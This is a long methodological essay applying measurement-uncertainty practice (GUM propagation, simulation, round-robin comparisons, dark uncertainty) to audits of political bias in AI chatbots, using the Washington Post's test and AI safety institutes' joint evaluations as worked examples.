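The inputs are the observed score and any corrections to it, including corrections whose best estimate is zero. JCGM (2008) gives the combined standard uncertainty u(y) as

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ r(xᵢ, xⱼ) u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ)

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of an input, and cᵢ is its sensitivity coefficient, the change in y per unit change in xᵢ (the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ). The correlation between the errors of two inputs is r(xᵢ, xⱼ). The first sum covers every input once, and the second covers every pair.

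For example, the correction for a grader's errors is p = (q − b)/(a − b). For the model that scored 94 percent in Anthropic's audit, the coefficients convert the uncertainties in q, a and b into contributions to the uncertainty in the corrected score, p.

| Input | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score q | 0.6 points | 1.30 | 0.8 points |
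| Pass rate for even-handed pairs a | 1.0 | −1.25 | 1.2 |
| Pass rate for uneven pairs b | 5.7 | −0.05 | 0.3 |

The least certain input, b, contributes the least because its coefficient is so small.

No equation connects a prompt's wording to a score, so nobody can calculate the wording's sensitivity coefficient. JCGM lets a laboratory measure such a coefficient instead, by changing one input while holding the others constant. For a bias score, an experiment that varies only the prompt, or only the apparent asker, measures the coefficient for that input.

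The right-hand sum matters when one error affects several inputs. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, they have a resistance of 10,000 ohms with an uncertainty of 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten in the same direction. A plain root sum of squares would give 0.32 ohms. The same problem arises when an auditor adds or averages results from ten audits that used the same unusual prompt. In a comparison between two models, however, one coefficient is +1 and the other is −1, so a shared error makes the right-hand sum negative and reduces the uncertainty.

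### Where the formula breaks down

The law treats f as a straight line near the best estimate. This approximation is good when the uncertainties are small and the result is far from any limit. JCGM's supplement on simulation describes what happens when either condition fails.

One of its examples is the calibration of a microwave power meter, where the result is the sum of two squares and so can't be negative. If the best estimate of both inputs is zero, a tiny change in either has practically no effect on the result, so both sensitivity coefficients are zero and the law gives an uncertainty of zero. Adding higher-order terms gives a sensible standard uncertainty, but half of the usual symmetric interval is still negative, which is impossible. The correct interval runs from 0 to 0.00015.

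Percentages have the same problem near 0 and 100. If a model gives no one-sided answers to 19 questions, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives an uncertainty of zero. But a model that gives one-sided answers 15 percent of the time would produce that result about one time in twenty.

The law can also miss effects that appear only in combination. In JCGM's calibration of a 100 g weight, the effect of air density depends on the weight's density. Both densities have a sensitivity coefficient of zero at their best estimates, so the law leaves them out and gives an uncertainty of 0.054 mg. Simulation gives 0.075 mg, which is 40 percent more. The same would happen with a bias score if a word limit affected it mainly when combined with another instruction.

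The coverage factor of 2 assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In another of JCGM's examples, four inputs are added, and one has a flat distribution ten times as wide as the others. The usual method gives the correct standard uncertainty, but its 95 percent interval is ±19.9, compared with ±17.0 from simulation. A flat distribution has no tails, so a factor of about 2 is too large.

To run a simulation, the auditor

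- chooses a probability distribution for each input
- draws one value at random from each distribution and calculates the result
- repeats this, typically a million times
- sorts the results and cuts off 2.5 percent at each end

The remaining simulated results form a 95 percent interval, which can be lopsided and never includes values that the equation cannot produce. If the distribution is very lopsided, the auditor can instead report the shortest interval that contains 95 percent of the results. JCGM (2023) lists both the propagation law and simulation as parts of the GUM. Simulation removes the approximations from the calculation, but it requires the same judgements about the inputs, and a poor choice of input distribution harms the results of both methods.

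### The Washington Post's test

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a test that The Washington Post ran on six models in June 2026, using the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

The Post sent the questions through each model's API and used a system prompt to instruct the model to write at most 30 words, keep to a ninth-grade reading level, avoid mentioning the prompt, avoid the first person and leave "the essay" without a title. The earlier study had used the same prompt with a higher word limit. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, that study's designers wanted answers close to what typical users might see.

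The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, as The Decoder reports it, and the standard uncertainty from sampling 30 questions.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Sampling uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 7.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 8.4 |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 4.6 |

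With 30 questions, each answer accounts for 3.3 points. Only three answers separate Grok from Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab promotes as conservative. For Gemini, doubling the sampling uncertainty gives an interval from −2 to 16 percent, while the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives about 2 to 21 percent.

The Post asked every question five times, because models can answer the same question differently, and had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b sort the answers. The shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable, and Schaul reports that gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reporter in 98 percent of cases. These are useful checks of repeatability and scoring, but neither could reveal an effect of the prompt, which stayed the same throughout.

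Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings in general. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context when it discusses politics.

### The same questions under other conditions

A critic of the test repeated it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and published the code and data. The results with the Post's prompt were similar to the Post's own. The critic next removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions that seemed to present a fringe position as one side of the debate.

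| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The replication's 38.0 percent for Claude corresponds to 11.4 answers out of 30, while the Post counted 13. A difference of fewer than two answers could easily be chance, but the later drops are far too large for that.

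None of the removed instructions mentions politics. The 30-word limit has an obvious effect because it leaves little room for a counterargument. The rest of the prompt mattered too, and the critic tested its sentences separately to try to find out why. The instruction about the essay's title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level, possibly because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side. That difference was within the margin of error, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that an auditor could easily include a large influence quantity without noticing.

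On the same 30 questions, changing the prompt moves GPT-5.5 from 34 to 80 percent, a change of 46 points. The critic attributed the whole range from 15.8 to 80 percent to the prompt, but the last step in the table changed the questions instead. Leaving out the fringe questions accounts for the other 18 points.

A question stayed in the test only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One question that failed was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans don't want that either, so a model that argues only against conquest is hardly taking the Democrats' side. The Post's scoring still counts such a model as giving only left-leaning arguments, and it credited Gemini with balance for offering an argument in favour.

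The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the exclusion and 95 after it, or five answers per question for 30 questions and then 19. If those counts are right, all 14 of Claude's one-sided answers without a system prompt, and 36 of GPT-5.5's 51, were to the 11 excluded questions.

### A budget for the 80 percent

A reader may learn only that "GPT-5.5 gives exclusively left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers to political questions". The budget then has to cover both the word limit and the list of questions, because neither is in the sentence.

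| Source | What the auditor knows | Type | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and random variation in answers | 24 of 30 answers | A | 7.3 points |
| Test conditions | Anywhere from 15.8% to 80% | B | 32.1/√3 = 18.5 |
| Scoring | Disagreement on 2% of answers | B | 2/√3 = 1.2 |
| **Combined** | | | **20.0** |

All the sensitivity coefficients are 1, and the calculation treats the three errors as independent. Random variation between runs has no separate row because the scatter across the 30 answers already includes it.

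Test conditions account for 86 percent of the combined variance, so the total uncertainty would have fallen only from 20.0 to 18.6 points if the Post had asked 3,000 questions instead of 30.

The best estimate also has to change, because 80 ± 40 percent would extend to 120 percent, and 80 is at the very end of the range of conditions. When the limits are lopsided like this, JCGM suggests correcting the estimate to the midpoint, which is 48 percent. With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 48 ± 40 percent, or 8 to 88 percent. The sampling uncertainty is also larger for a share near one half than for one near 80 percent (9.1 points instead of 7.3), but this only raises the total uncertainty to 20.7 points.

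The factor of 2 is too large here, as in JCGM's example, because the flat distribution contributes most of the combined uncertainty. Combining a flat distribution from 15.8 to 80 with a bell-shaped error of 7.4 points gives a 95 percent interval from about 13 to 83 percent.

The usual method fails more visibly for Claude, because its result of 22 ± 31 percent includes negative shares. The conditions range from 0 to 43.3 percent, which gives a standard uncertainty of 12.5 points and a combined standard uncertainty of 15.5. A simulation can avoid negative shares by drawing a true share between 0 and 43.3 percent and then generating 30 answers from it. The middle 95 percent of the simulated scores runs from 0 to 50 percent.

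### How much the judgements matter

The Type A entry also involves a judgement, because the formula treats the 30 questions as a random sample of political questions, but researchers chose them for their prominence in American politics. If the claim covers only these 30 questions, their selection adds no uncertainty, and only the variation between repeated answers remains.

The scoring entry is based on the cautious assumption that the disagreements between the reporter and the model could all be the reporter's errors, all in the same direction. Doubling the entry would hardly change the total. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels in the replication.

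By far the most important judgement is about test conditions. Nobody draws them at random, and 15.8 and 80 percent are the lowest and highest results that two people obtained. Other prompts could give results outside that range. The Polarization Research Lab found that a simple request for neutrality significantly reduced the left-leaning slant that people perceived in models' answers, so a prompt with that request might give a result below 15.8 percent.

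The next table keeps the other two entries and changes only the assumption about conditions.

| Conditions that the claim covers | Best estimate | From conditions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the Post's | 80% | 0 points | 7.4 points |
| The Post's prompt, with or without a word limit (62.0–80%) | 71% | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Any of the prompts, same 30 questions (34.0–80%) | 57% | 13.3 | 15.2 |
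| All conditions, middle values more likely | 48% | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| All conditions, equally likely | 48% | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| One extreme or the other, nothing between | 48% | 32.1 | 32.9 |

The fourth row uses a triangular distribution, whose standard deviation is the half-width divided by √6. JCGM considers this shape more realistic when values near the limits are less likely than those in the middle, but there is little reason to assume that here. People seldom ask a chatbot for 30-word answers, so a budget for ordinary use should probably give more weight to the lower half of the range.

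The combined uncertainty ranges from 7 to 33 points, even though every row uses the same answers from the same model. JCGM advises collecting more data when an entry with a flat distribution contributes a lot to the total. An auditor could do this by asking the 30 questions with limits of 30, 60, 120 and 240 words, both with and without the other four instructions. Five answers to each question under each condition would make 1,200 per model. The results would show how the score changes with length and whether the word limit's effect depends on the other instructions.

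### One wide interval or two results

An interval from 13 to 83 percent is of little use because it excludes only the claims that GPT-5.5 almost always or almost never gives one-sided answers. The interval is this wide because "answers to political questions" under-specifies the measurand, not because the Post measured carelessly. The score under the Post's own conditions has an uncertainty of only 7.4 points.

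Most readers would say that a 30-word limit changes what the test measures, so by the rule for separating definition from budget, the limit belongs in the definition. The same goes for removing a third of the questions. Once the conditions are in the definition, the auditor can report two results:

- With the Post's prompt and its 30-word limit, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 ± 15 percent of answers.
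- With no system prompt, it did so in 34 ± 20 percent of answers to the same questions.

The ±20 includes a sampling uncertainty of 8.6 points, which assumes that the five answers to each question always agree. Another 5.0 points come from the replication's graders, who disagreed on 8.7 percent of answers in this condition. The root sum of squares of the two is 10.0 points, which a coverage factor of 2 expands to 20.

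These intervals, from 65 to 95 percent and from 14 to 54 percent, do not overlap, so the prompt makes a large difference. Reporting a single wide interval would hide this. A company that wants a voice assistant to answer in one or two sentences should worry about the 80 percent result, while the 34 percent result is more relevant to a developer who lets the model write at length.

The distinction may also explain some of the companies' replies. OpenAI could have failed to reproduce the findings simply because it tested under different conditions. This is a guess, since neither OpenAI nor Google said which prompt it had used in the replies Schaul quotes.

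### The gap between two models

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude can be measured more precisely than either model's position. The uncertainty from test conditions is 18.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 12.5 for Claude. If the two errors were independent, the uncertainty of the gap would be √(18.5² + 12.5²), or about 22 points.

But every change of conditions lowered both scores, and across the four conditions in the table, using the Post's own result for its prompt, they have a correlation of 0.93. The propagation law then gives

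√(18.5² + 12.5² − 2 × 0.93 × 18.5 × 12.5) = 8.3 points

Four conditions are too few to estimate a correlation well, and this figure leaves out sampling uncertainty. The gap still supports the conclusion, because GPT-5.5 gave more one-sided answers than Claude in all four conditions. The gap was 37 points in the Post's test, 45 without the word limit, 25 without a system prompt and 16 without the fringe questions.

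### Limits of the replication

The replication covers only two of the six models, so it cannot show whether Gemini would keep its lead under other conditions. The critic also made the changes in only one order. The critic removed the word limit while the other four instructions were still in place, and the resulting 18-point drop for GPT-5.5 might have been larger or smaller without them.

Language models did most of the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 checked each other's judgements, and Fable 5 accepted only 85 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the disputes were about answers without a word limit, where Fable 5 sometimes counted a brief mention of right-leaning ideas as presenting both sides. If the critic scored equally many answers in each condition, about a third of the answers without a limit could be disputed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgement matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in 90 percent of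 the disputed cases, and the critic reviewed 20 of these by hand and agreed with both models on 19. The 62.0 and 16.7 percent are still the least certain figures in the replication, but they don't affect the budget's total of 20 points, which depends only on the two ends of the range.

Someone else might also set the threshold for fringe questions at 20 or 40 percent instead of 30, which could keep a different set of questions and change the final score.

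The scoring rule has a larger effect. A model that always describes both sides and then recommends the left-wing policy would score zero on the Post's measure. The critic therefore had the two graders rescore the answers under stricter criteria. The table shows the results for the questions left after the exclusion.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
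| Right-leaning arguments missing or without substance | 21.1% | 0% |
| At least some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |

Most of GPT-5.5's left-of-centre answers were moderate. The graders placed only 10.5 percent of all its answers solidly on the left, and none of Claude's. The finer scoring therefore supports the claim that GPT-5.5 leans left, even though the model usually presents both sides when it has the space.

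The 72.6 percent is close to the Post's 80 percent but does not confirm it, because the two figures measure different things. The graders could also have mistaken the slant of a question for the slant of an answer. One question asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or whether "academic freedom" should prevail, and a centrist could easily defend academic freedom. The critic added the measure of overall leaning partly for this reason.

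Changing the scoring rule moves GPT-5.5's result from 15.8 to 72.6 percent on the same answers. If a report referred only to "left-leaning answers" without naming the rule, treating every value in that range as equally likely would add 16 points to the budget, nearly as much as the test conditions do.

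## What would a round-robin comparison between laboratories add?

An uncertainty budget can include only the sources that the auditor has thought of. For example, an instruction about an essay's title may have changed GPT-5.5's score in The Washington Post's test, and few auditors would have listed it. Metrologists look for such omissions with a round robin, in which several laboratories independently measure the same object and compare results. If the results differ by more than the stated uncertainties allow, at least one budget is incomplete.

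### One engine, eight laboratories

The object the laboratories measure has to be stable, or nobody could tell a change in the object from a difference between laboratories. Aoki, Leão and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing*, analyse a Brazilian comparison in which eight laboratories measured the power of one engine at several speeds. General Motors had developed the engine as a standard and measured how much its power varied naturally.

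Participants normally work blind, without seeing each other's results, so that nobody adjusts a measurement to fit in. The organiser then compares each result with a reference value, which comes either from an expert laboratory or from a consensus of the participants. The usual yardstick is the normalised error,

E = (x − X) / √(U² + U(ref)²)

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and U(ref) are their expanded uncertainties. A value between −1 and +1 counts as agreement. A laboratory can fail because its result is far off or because its stated uncertainty is too small. It can also pass by stating an enormous uncertainty, so organisers need to look at U as well.

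In an invented example, five laboratories measure how often a model gives one-sided answers, and each states an expanded uncertainty of 4 percentage points. An expert laboratory supplies a reference value of 44 ± 3 percent.

| Invented laboratory | Score | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −0.8 |
| B | 46% | +0.4 |
| C | 52% | +1.6 |
| D | 37% | −1.4 |
| E | 50% | +1.2 |

Three of the five results disagree with the reference. Some are too high and some too low, so a single correction would not fix them all.

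### Repeatability, reproducibility and dark uncertainty

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, expresses repeatability as a standard deviation s(r), from one laboratory's repeated measurements, and reproducibility as a standard deviation s(R), from different laboratories applying the same method. The two are related by

s(R)² = s(r)² + s(L)²

where s(L) is the standard deviation of the differences between laboratories.

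In the invented example, suppose each laboratory estimated its uncertainty by rerunning its own audit, so that s(r) is 2 points. The standard deviation of the five scores, s(R), is 6.4 points, so s(L) is √(6.4² − 2²), or 6.1. In 95 percent of cases, two results from the same laboratory should differ by less than 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, and two results from different laboratories by less than 2.8 × 6.4, or about 18. The factor of 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, where the √2 accounts for errors in both results. Metrologists call these limits critical differences, and a European Commission report on food analysis (2004) has an annex on them.

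A random-effects model asks a slightly different question, which is how much of the spread the laboratories' own budgets fail to explain. It treats each result as

xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

where μ is the value common to all laboratories, εᵢ is the error that laboratory i's stated uncertainty covers, and λᵢ is an additional shift that its budget does not cover. The standard deviation of these shifts, τ, is the dark uncertainty. When all laboratories state the same standard uncertainty u, a simple estimate is

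τ² = s² − u² = 41 − 4 = 37

which gives τ = 6.1 points. Here τ equals s(L) because the laboratories budgeted only for repeatability. If they had included realistic entries for the prompt and the grader, u would have been larger and τ smaller, although the scores would have been just as far apart.

Dark uncertainty also affects the average of the five scores, which is 45 percent. Based on the stated uncertainties alone, the expanded uncertainty of that average is 2 × 2/√5, or 1.8 points. Based on the actual spread, the standard uncertainty is 6.4/√5, or 2.9 points. With only five results, the coverage factor is 2.8, so the average is 45 ± 8 percent.

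If every laboratory added τ to its budget, all five would agree with the reference, but this would prove little because τ comes from the same results. A second round would test the larger budgets properly. With only five laboratories, the estimate of the spread is also rough, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 18 points. Twenty laboratories with the same standard deviation would narrow it to about 5 to 9.

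Chemists have found a lot of dark uncertainty in their own results. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared uncertainties calculated by the GUM's approach with reproducibility standard deviations for the same methods, and found that the calculated uncertainties were generally much smaller. A 2012 brief they drafted under the same title gives the example of lead in tuna. The laboratories' stated uncertainties implied that their results would have a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure was 0.122, about four times as much. The brief also cites a study in which laboratories that based their uncertainty on repeatability alone were by far the most likely to have errors much larger than they had stated. Most bias audits that report an error bar calculate it in a similar way.

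### Three institutes and one open model

Government institutes that test AI for safety have come close to holding a round robin, though not for political bias. They belong to a network founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed. It has ten members, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

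In the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives each institute's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

| Institute | GSM8K, final | SQuAD2.0 | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
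|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 89.9 percent, although its prompt used the same worked examples as the American institute's. The three teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their programs extracted the final answer. After they corrected these, the standard deviation between institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9, not far above the stated uncertainties.

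Singapore could not have found this problem by calculating a better error bar. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the usual formula would have given an interval of about 88 to 92 percent around the score of 89.9 percent, and the corrected score lies outside it. A bias audit could have the same fault without anyone noticing, because it lacks the answer key and published scores that can suggest a mathematics result is too low. For example, if a length limit cuts off the end of an answer, and the model tends to put the counterargument last, the answer will look one-sided.

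The SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated uncertainties. The institutes had deliberately chosen different prompts to see how much they mattered, so the cause of the spread was known, but the stated uncertainties did not include it. A reader who saw only the American result would have thought it measured the model's reading ability to within a point.

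The next two exercises involved more institutes but less duplication. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute had people check the answers in its own language. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and data leaks once for each combination of model and language, and the other institutes helped annotate the results. Some annotators forced borderline cases into "pass" or "fail", while others marked them as not applicable. This kind of difference could easily produce dark uncertainty in a bias audit too.

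In the cybersecurity part of that exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia first ran the same baseline tests to check that their set-ups were consistent. Each then varied different settings. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate, while changing the agent's prompt had no significant effect. Dividing up the settings this way is efficient for measuring sensitivity coefficients, but it isn't designed to measure dark uncertainty. The team's statistical model has terms for settings such as temperature and prompts, but none for the laboratory.

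### Singapore and Korea

The most informative comparison so far involved only two laboratories. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents could do office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee by email, without leaking private data. They agreed on the scenarios and grading criteria, but each ran the tests in its own environment. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports a first round from January, with 11 scenarios. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second from June, with 12 scenarios and a different set of models.

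The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every correctness and safety criterion. The last column gives the difference between the institutes divided by its expanded uncertainty, which includes only the uncertainty from sampling runs.

| Round and agent | Singapore | Korea | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, A | 39.4% | 8.2% | 2.9 |
| January, B | 13.6% | 2.9% | 1.5 |
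| June, Singapore's scenarios, A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 0.1 |
| June, Singapore's scenarios, B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 1.3 |
| June, Singapore's scenarios, C | 23.3% | 26.7% | −0.2 |
| June, Korea's scenarios, A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 0.1 |
| June, Korea's scenarios, B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 0.3 |
| June, Korea's scenarios, C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.1 |

The normalised differences are slightly too small because the simple formula includes variation in scenario difficulty in the uncertainty. That variation cancels out here, since both institutes used the same scenarios.

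In January, both institutes ranked the agents in the same order, with A first and C last, but Singapore's score for A was almost five times Korea's. The institutes attributed the gaps to their different set-ups, including the software that connects the model to its tools. By June they had refined the tests, and five of the six pairs of scores agreed. The refinements may explain some of the improvement, but we can't tell how much because the agents and scenarios had also changed.

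The two laboratories also disagreed on another measure, even though they agreed on this one. In Korea's scenarios, agent C met 90 percent of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 74 percent in Korea's. Singapore had left out eight of the agent's 60 runs because they reached a length limit, while Korea left out none. Even if those eight runs had met no criteria, Singapore's figure would still have been 79 percent. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems, even on the same test.

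### A design for bias scores

A round robin for bias scores could combine the open-weight model from the pilot with the independent systems from the Singapore–Korea test. The organiser would have to decide how much to standardise. Giving every laboratory the same prompts and grader would mostly test whether they can run the same program. But if each laboratory could choose its own meaning of "bias", the spread in scores would be a poor guide to measurement error.

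| Element | The same for everyone | Each laboratory's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, chat template and numerical precision | Hardware and software that run it |
| Measurand | A written definition | None |
| Questions | A list of 100 contested US policy topics | The questions about each topic |
| Conditions | English, no system prompt, no length limit | Exact wording, number of repeats |
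| Grading | What counts as one-sided | People or models, and their instructions |

The definition might be "the percentage of answers that give arguments for only one side when a user asks about a policy on this list under these conditions". With 500 independent questions, the sampling uncertainty would be at most 2.2 points, so a dark uncertainty of 6 points would be easy to see.

Each laboratory would submit its plan, rules for excluding answers and uncertainty budget before running the model, and its scores before seeing any other laboratory's. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the renamed network's guidance for evaluators, describes writing down the plan in advance, or preregistration, as good practice. A laboratory that later finds a mistake should publish both the original and the corrected score, because only the original indicates how wrong a single audit can be. Singapore published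 both in the pilot.

NAAIMES also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to find a broken installation, but it would weaken a blind comparison, because laboratories that look for mistakes only when a score seems odd will end up closer to the expected score than they should. The organiser could instead have laboratories check their installations using a few non-political prompts and the next-word probabilities that a correctly installed model gives for them.

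In a second stage, the laboratories would exchange their answers, and each would grade every set. Five laboratories would produce 25 scores, one for each combination of answer set and grading method. These scores would separate differences in grading from differences in the answers, which the total spread alone would not do. If the scores differed mainly between grading methods, better rubrics would help most, and if they differed mainly between sets of answers, the cause would be the questions and prompts.

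The exercise should also include several models with different leanings. Aoki and colleagues describe each laboratory's results as α + βx, where x is the true value, α is a constant offset and β is a factor that stretches or compresses the scale. Testing one model isn't enough to separate α from β. When a laboratory compares two models, α cancels out, but β still scales the difference between them.

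The network's shared guidance does not yet cover bias measurements. NAAIMES excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to respond in certain ways and include bias scores. UK AISI says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### Why not circulate ChatGPT?

Hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, are poorly suited to a round robin, even though they are the models most people use. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. Even at temperature 0, answers can vary because of how the servers group requests. Providers also withdraw old models, after which nobody can repeat the measurement.

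This instability may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash's score changed between two parts of Sakhawat and colleagues' audit. The Singapore–Korea test in June also accessed its models through APIs, so some of the gap for agent B could have come from the servers rather than the institutes.

An organiser who has to use a hosted model can measure it at the start and end of the comparison. Suppose its score drifts from 40 to 43 percent. If its true score on the day of a laboratory's test could be anywhere in between, the drift adds a standard uncertainty of 1.5/√3, or 0.9 points. This is similar to the drift entry for the 10 kg reference weight, but it fails if the provider changes the model and then changes it back between the two measurements.

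Even with open weights, a laboratory can serve the model incorrectly. NAAIMES describes this as a particular risk when evaluators run the model themselves, for example with reduced numerical precision or the wrong chat template. Laboratories in a round robin can find such faults by comparing their installations.

A frozen model may also make the laboratories look more precise than they would be in everyday work. Chemists have this problem with test materials, which are often more finely ground and better mixed than ordinary samples, and the 2012 brief warns that precision estimates from them can be too optimistic. A chatbot with web search, memory and frequent updates is more like the ordinary sample, so the dark uncertainty from a frozen model is probably a minimum for chatbot audits.

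### Models with a planted lean

Without a reference value, a round robin can show that laboratories disagree but not which of them is right. One way to provide a reference might be to train models to have a known lean, as Rozado did with a left-wing and a right-wing model. An organiser could extend this by training a series of models from the same starting point, each with a larger share of partisan text in its training data than the last.

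Such a series can test whether an instrument identifies the direction of bias correctly, whether its score rises with the amount of partisan text, and how small a difference it can detect. But the organiser knows only what went into the training, not how far the model leans. A model trained on twice as much partisan text need not be twice as biased. The series also doesn't provide a zero point, because the starting model may already lean one way.

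An artificial lean may also be easier to detect than a natural one. A model trained on campaign speeches might use slogans, while an ordinary chatbot might only leave out an argument. An instrument that detects the slogans could miss the omission. Laboratories that test hardness face the same difficulty when they calibrate a machine on one material and use it on another.

A set of prepared answers is a better reference for the grading step alone. Writers could produce several hundred balanced answers, then remove all of one side's arguments from a known share of them. A laboratory could receive three such sets.

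| One-sided answers in the set | Laboratory's score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 48% |

These invented scores fit the line 8 + 0.8x, so α is 8 points and β is 0.8. The laboratory wrongly flags 8 percent of the balanced answers and catches 88 percent of the one-sided ones. It can use these rates to correct its later scores if real answers are about as easy to grade. It can't use the prepared answers to find errors from its questions or prompts, because no model has responded to those. The prepared answers also work best for obvious cases, since people may disagree about whether a subtler answer is one-sided.

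### When everyone makes the same mistake

Laboratories that share code, graders and assumptions can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose five laboratories use the same grader, whose error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and each adds an independent error of 2 points. Their scores will have a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so their average will seem to have a standard uncertainty of 2/√5, or 0.9 points. The actual uncertainty is √(5² + 0.9²), or 5.1 points. The random-effects model can't account for the grader's error because that error shifts all five scores equally. Similarly, in chemistry, reproducibility does not include the systematic error of a method that every laboratory uses, according to the 2012 brief.

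The Singapore–Korea tests had this weakness because both institutes used the same language model as the judge in each round. When people checked a tenth of the January runs, they disagreed with the judge on 18 percent of the safety judgements in both countries. According to Singapore AISI, one common mistake was to count an agent's access to sensitive information as a violation even when the agent had disclosed nothing. That would make agents look less safe in both sets of results, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

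A long list of participants doesn't guarantee independence either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of all ten members in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and tools for the agent tests, but there is no record of it running a model. The paper distinguishes contributing tasks to an evaluation from deciding its rules, such as which metrics and automatic graders to use. If two institutes decide the rules and nine take part, the result may contain only two independent judgements about method, or one if those two worked together.

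The exercise is still worth running, but the objection is a good reason to design it differently. The pilot found a real error even though the institutes were cooperating closely, and an error that only some laboratories make will show up in the spread of results. To help expose errors that laboratories might share, the organiser can assign graders from different developers and require some laboratories to use human graders. Each participant should also list the code, graders and questions that it shares with others. If laboratories with the same grader agree much better with one another than with the rest, the grader is probably responsible for part of the spread. Using several models as graders helps less than using the same number of independent graders, because the models' errors can be correlated, as Gara warned about a panel of nine.

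Shared political assumptions are harder to remove, because a group of university laboratories might all consider the same answer balanced, whatever software they used. The organiser could invite teams that expect to disagree, such as a progressive think tank and a conservative one, and have each write its own questions and recruit its own raters. If their scores agreed, readers on both sides would have more reason to trust them than if five like-minded laboratories had agreed. If their scores differed, the teams could exchange answers to find out whether they had drawn different answers from the model or graded the same answers differently.

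## Do published audits agree within their uncertainties?

Published audits often cover the same models, so comparing them is a rough substitute for a round robin, which nobody has yet held for political bias. Their results can look contradictory. In June 2026 The Washington Post found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Weeks later, a Swedish team found that the GPT model it tested wrote mostly neutral texts.

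### Six models before the Swedish election

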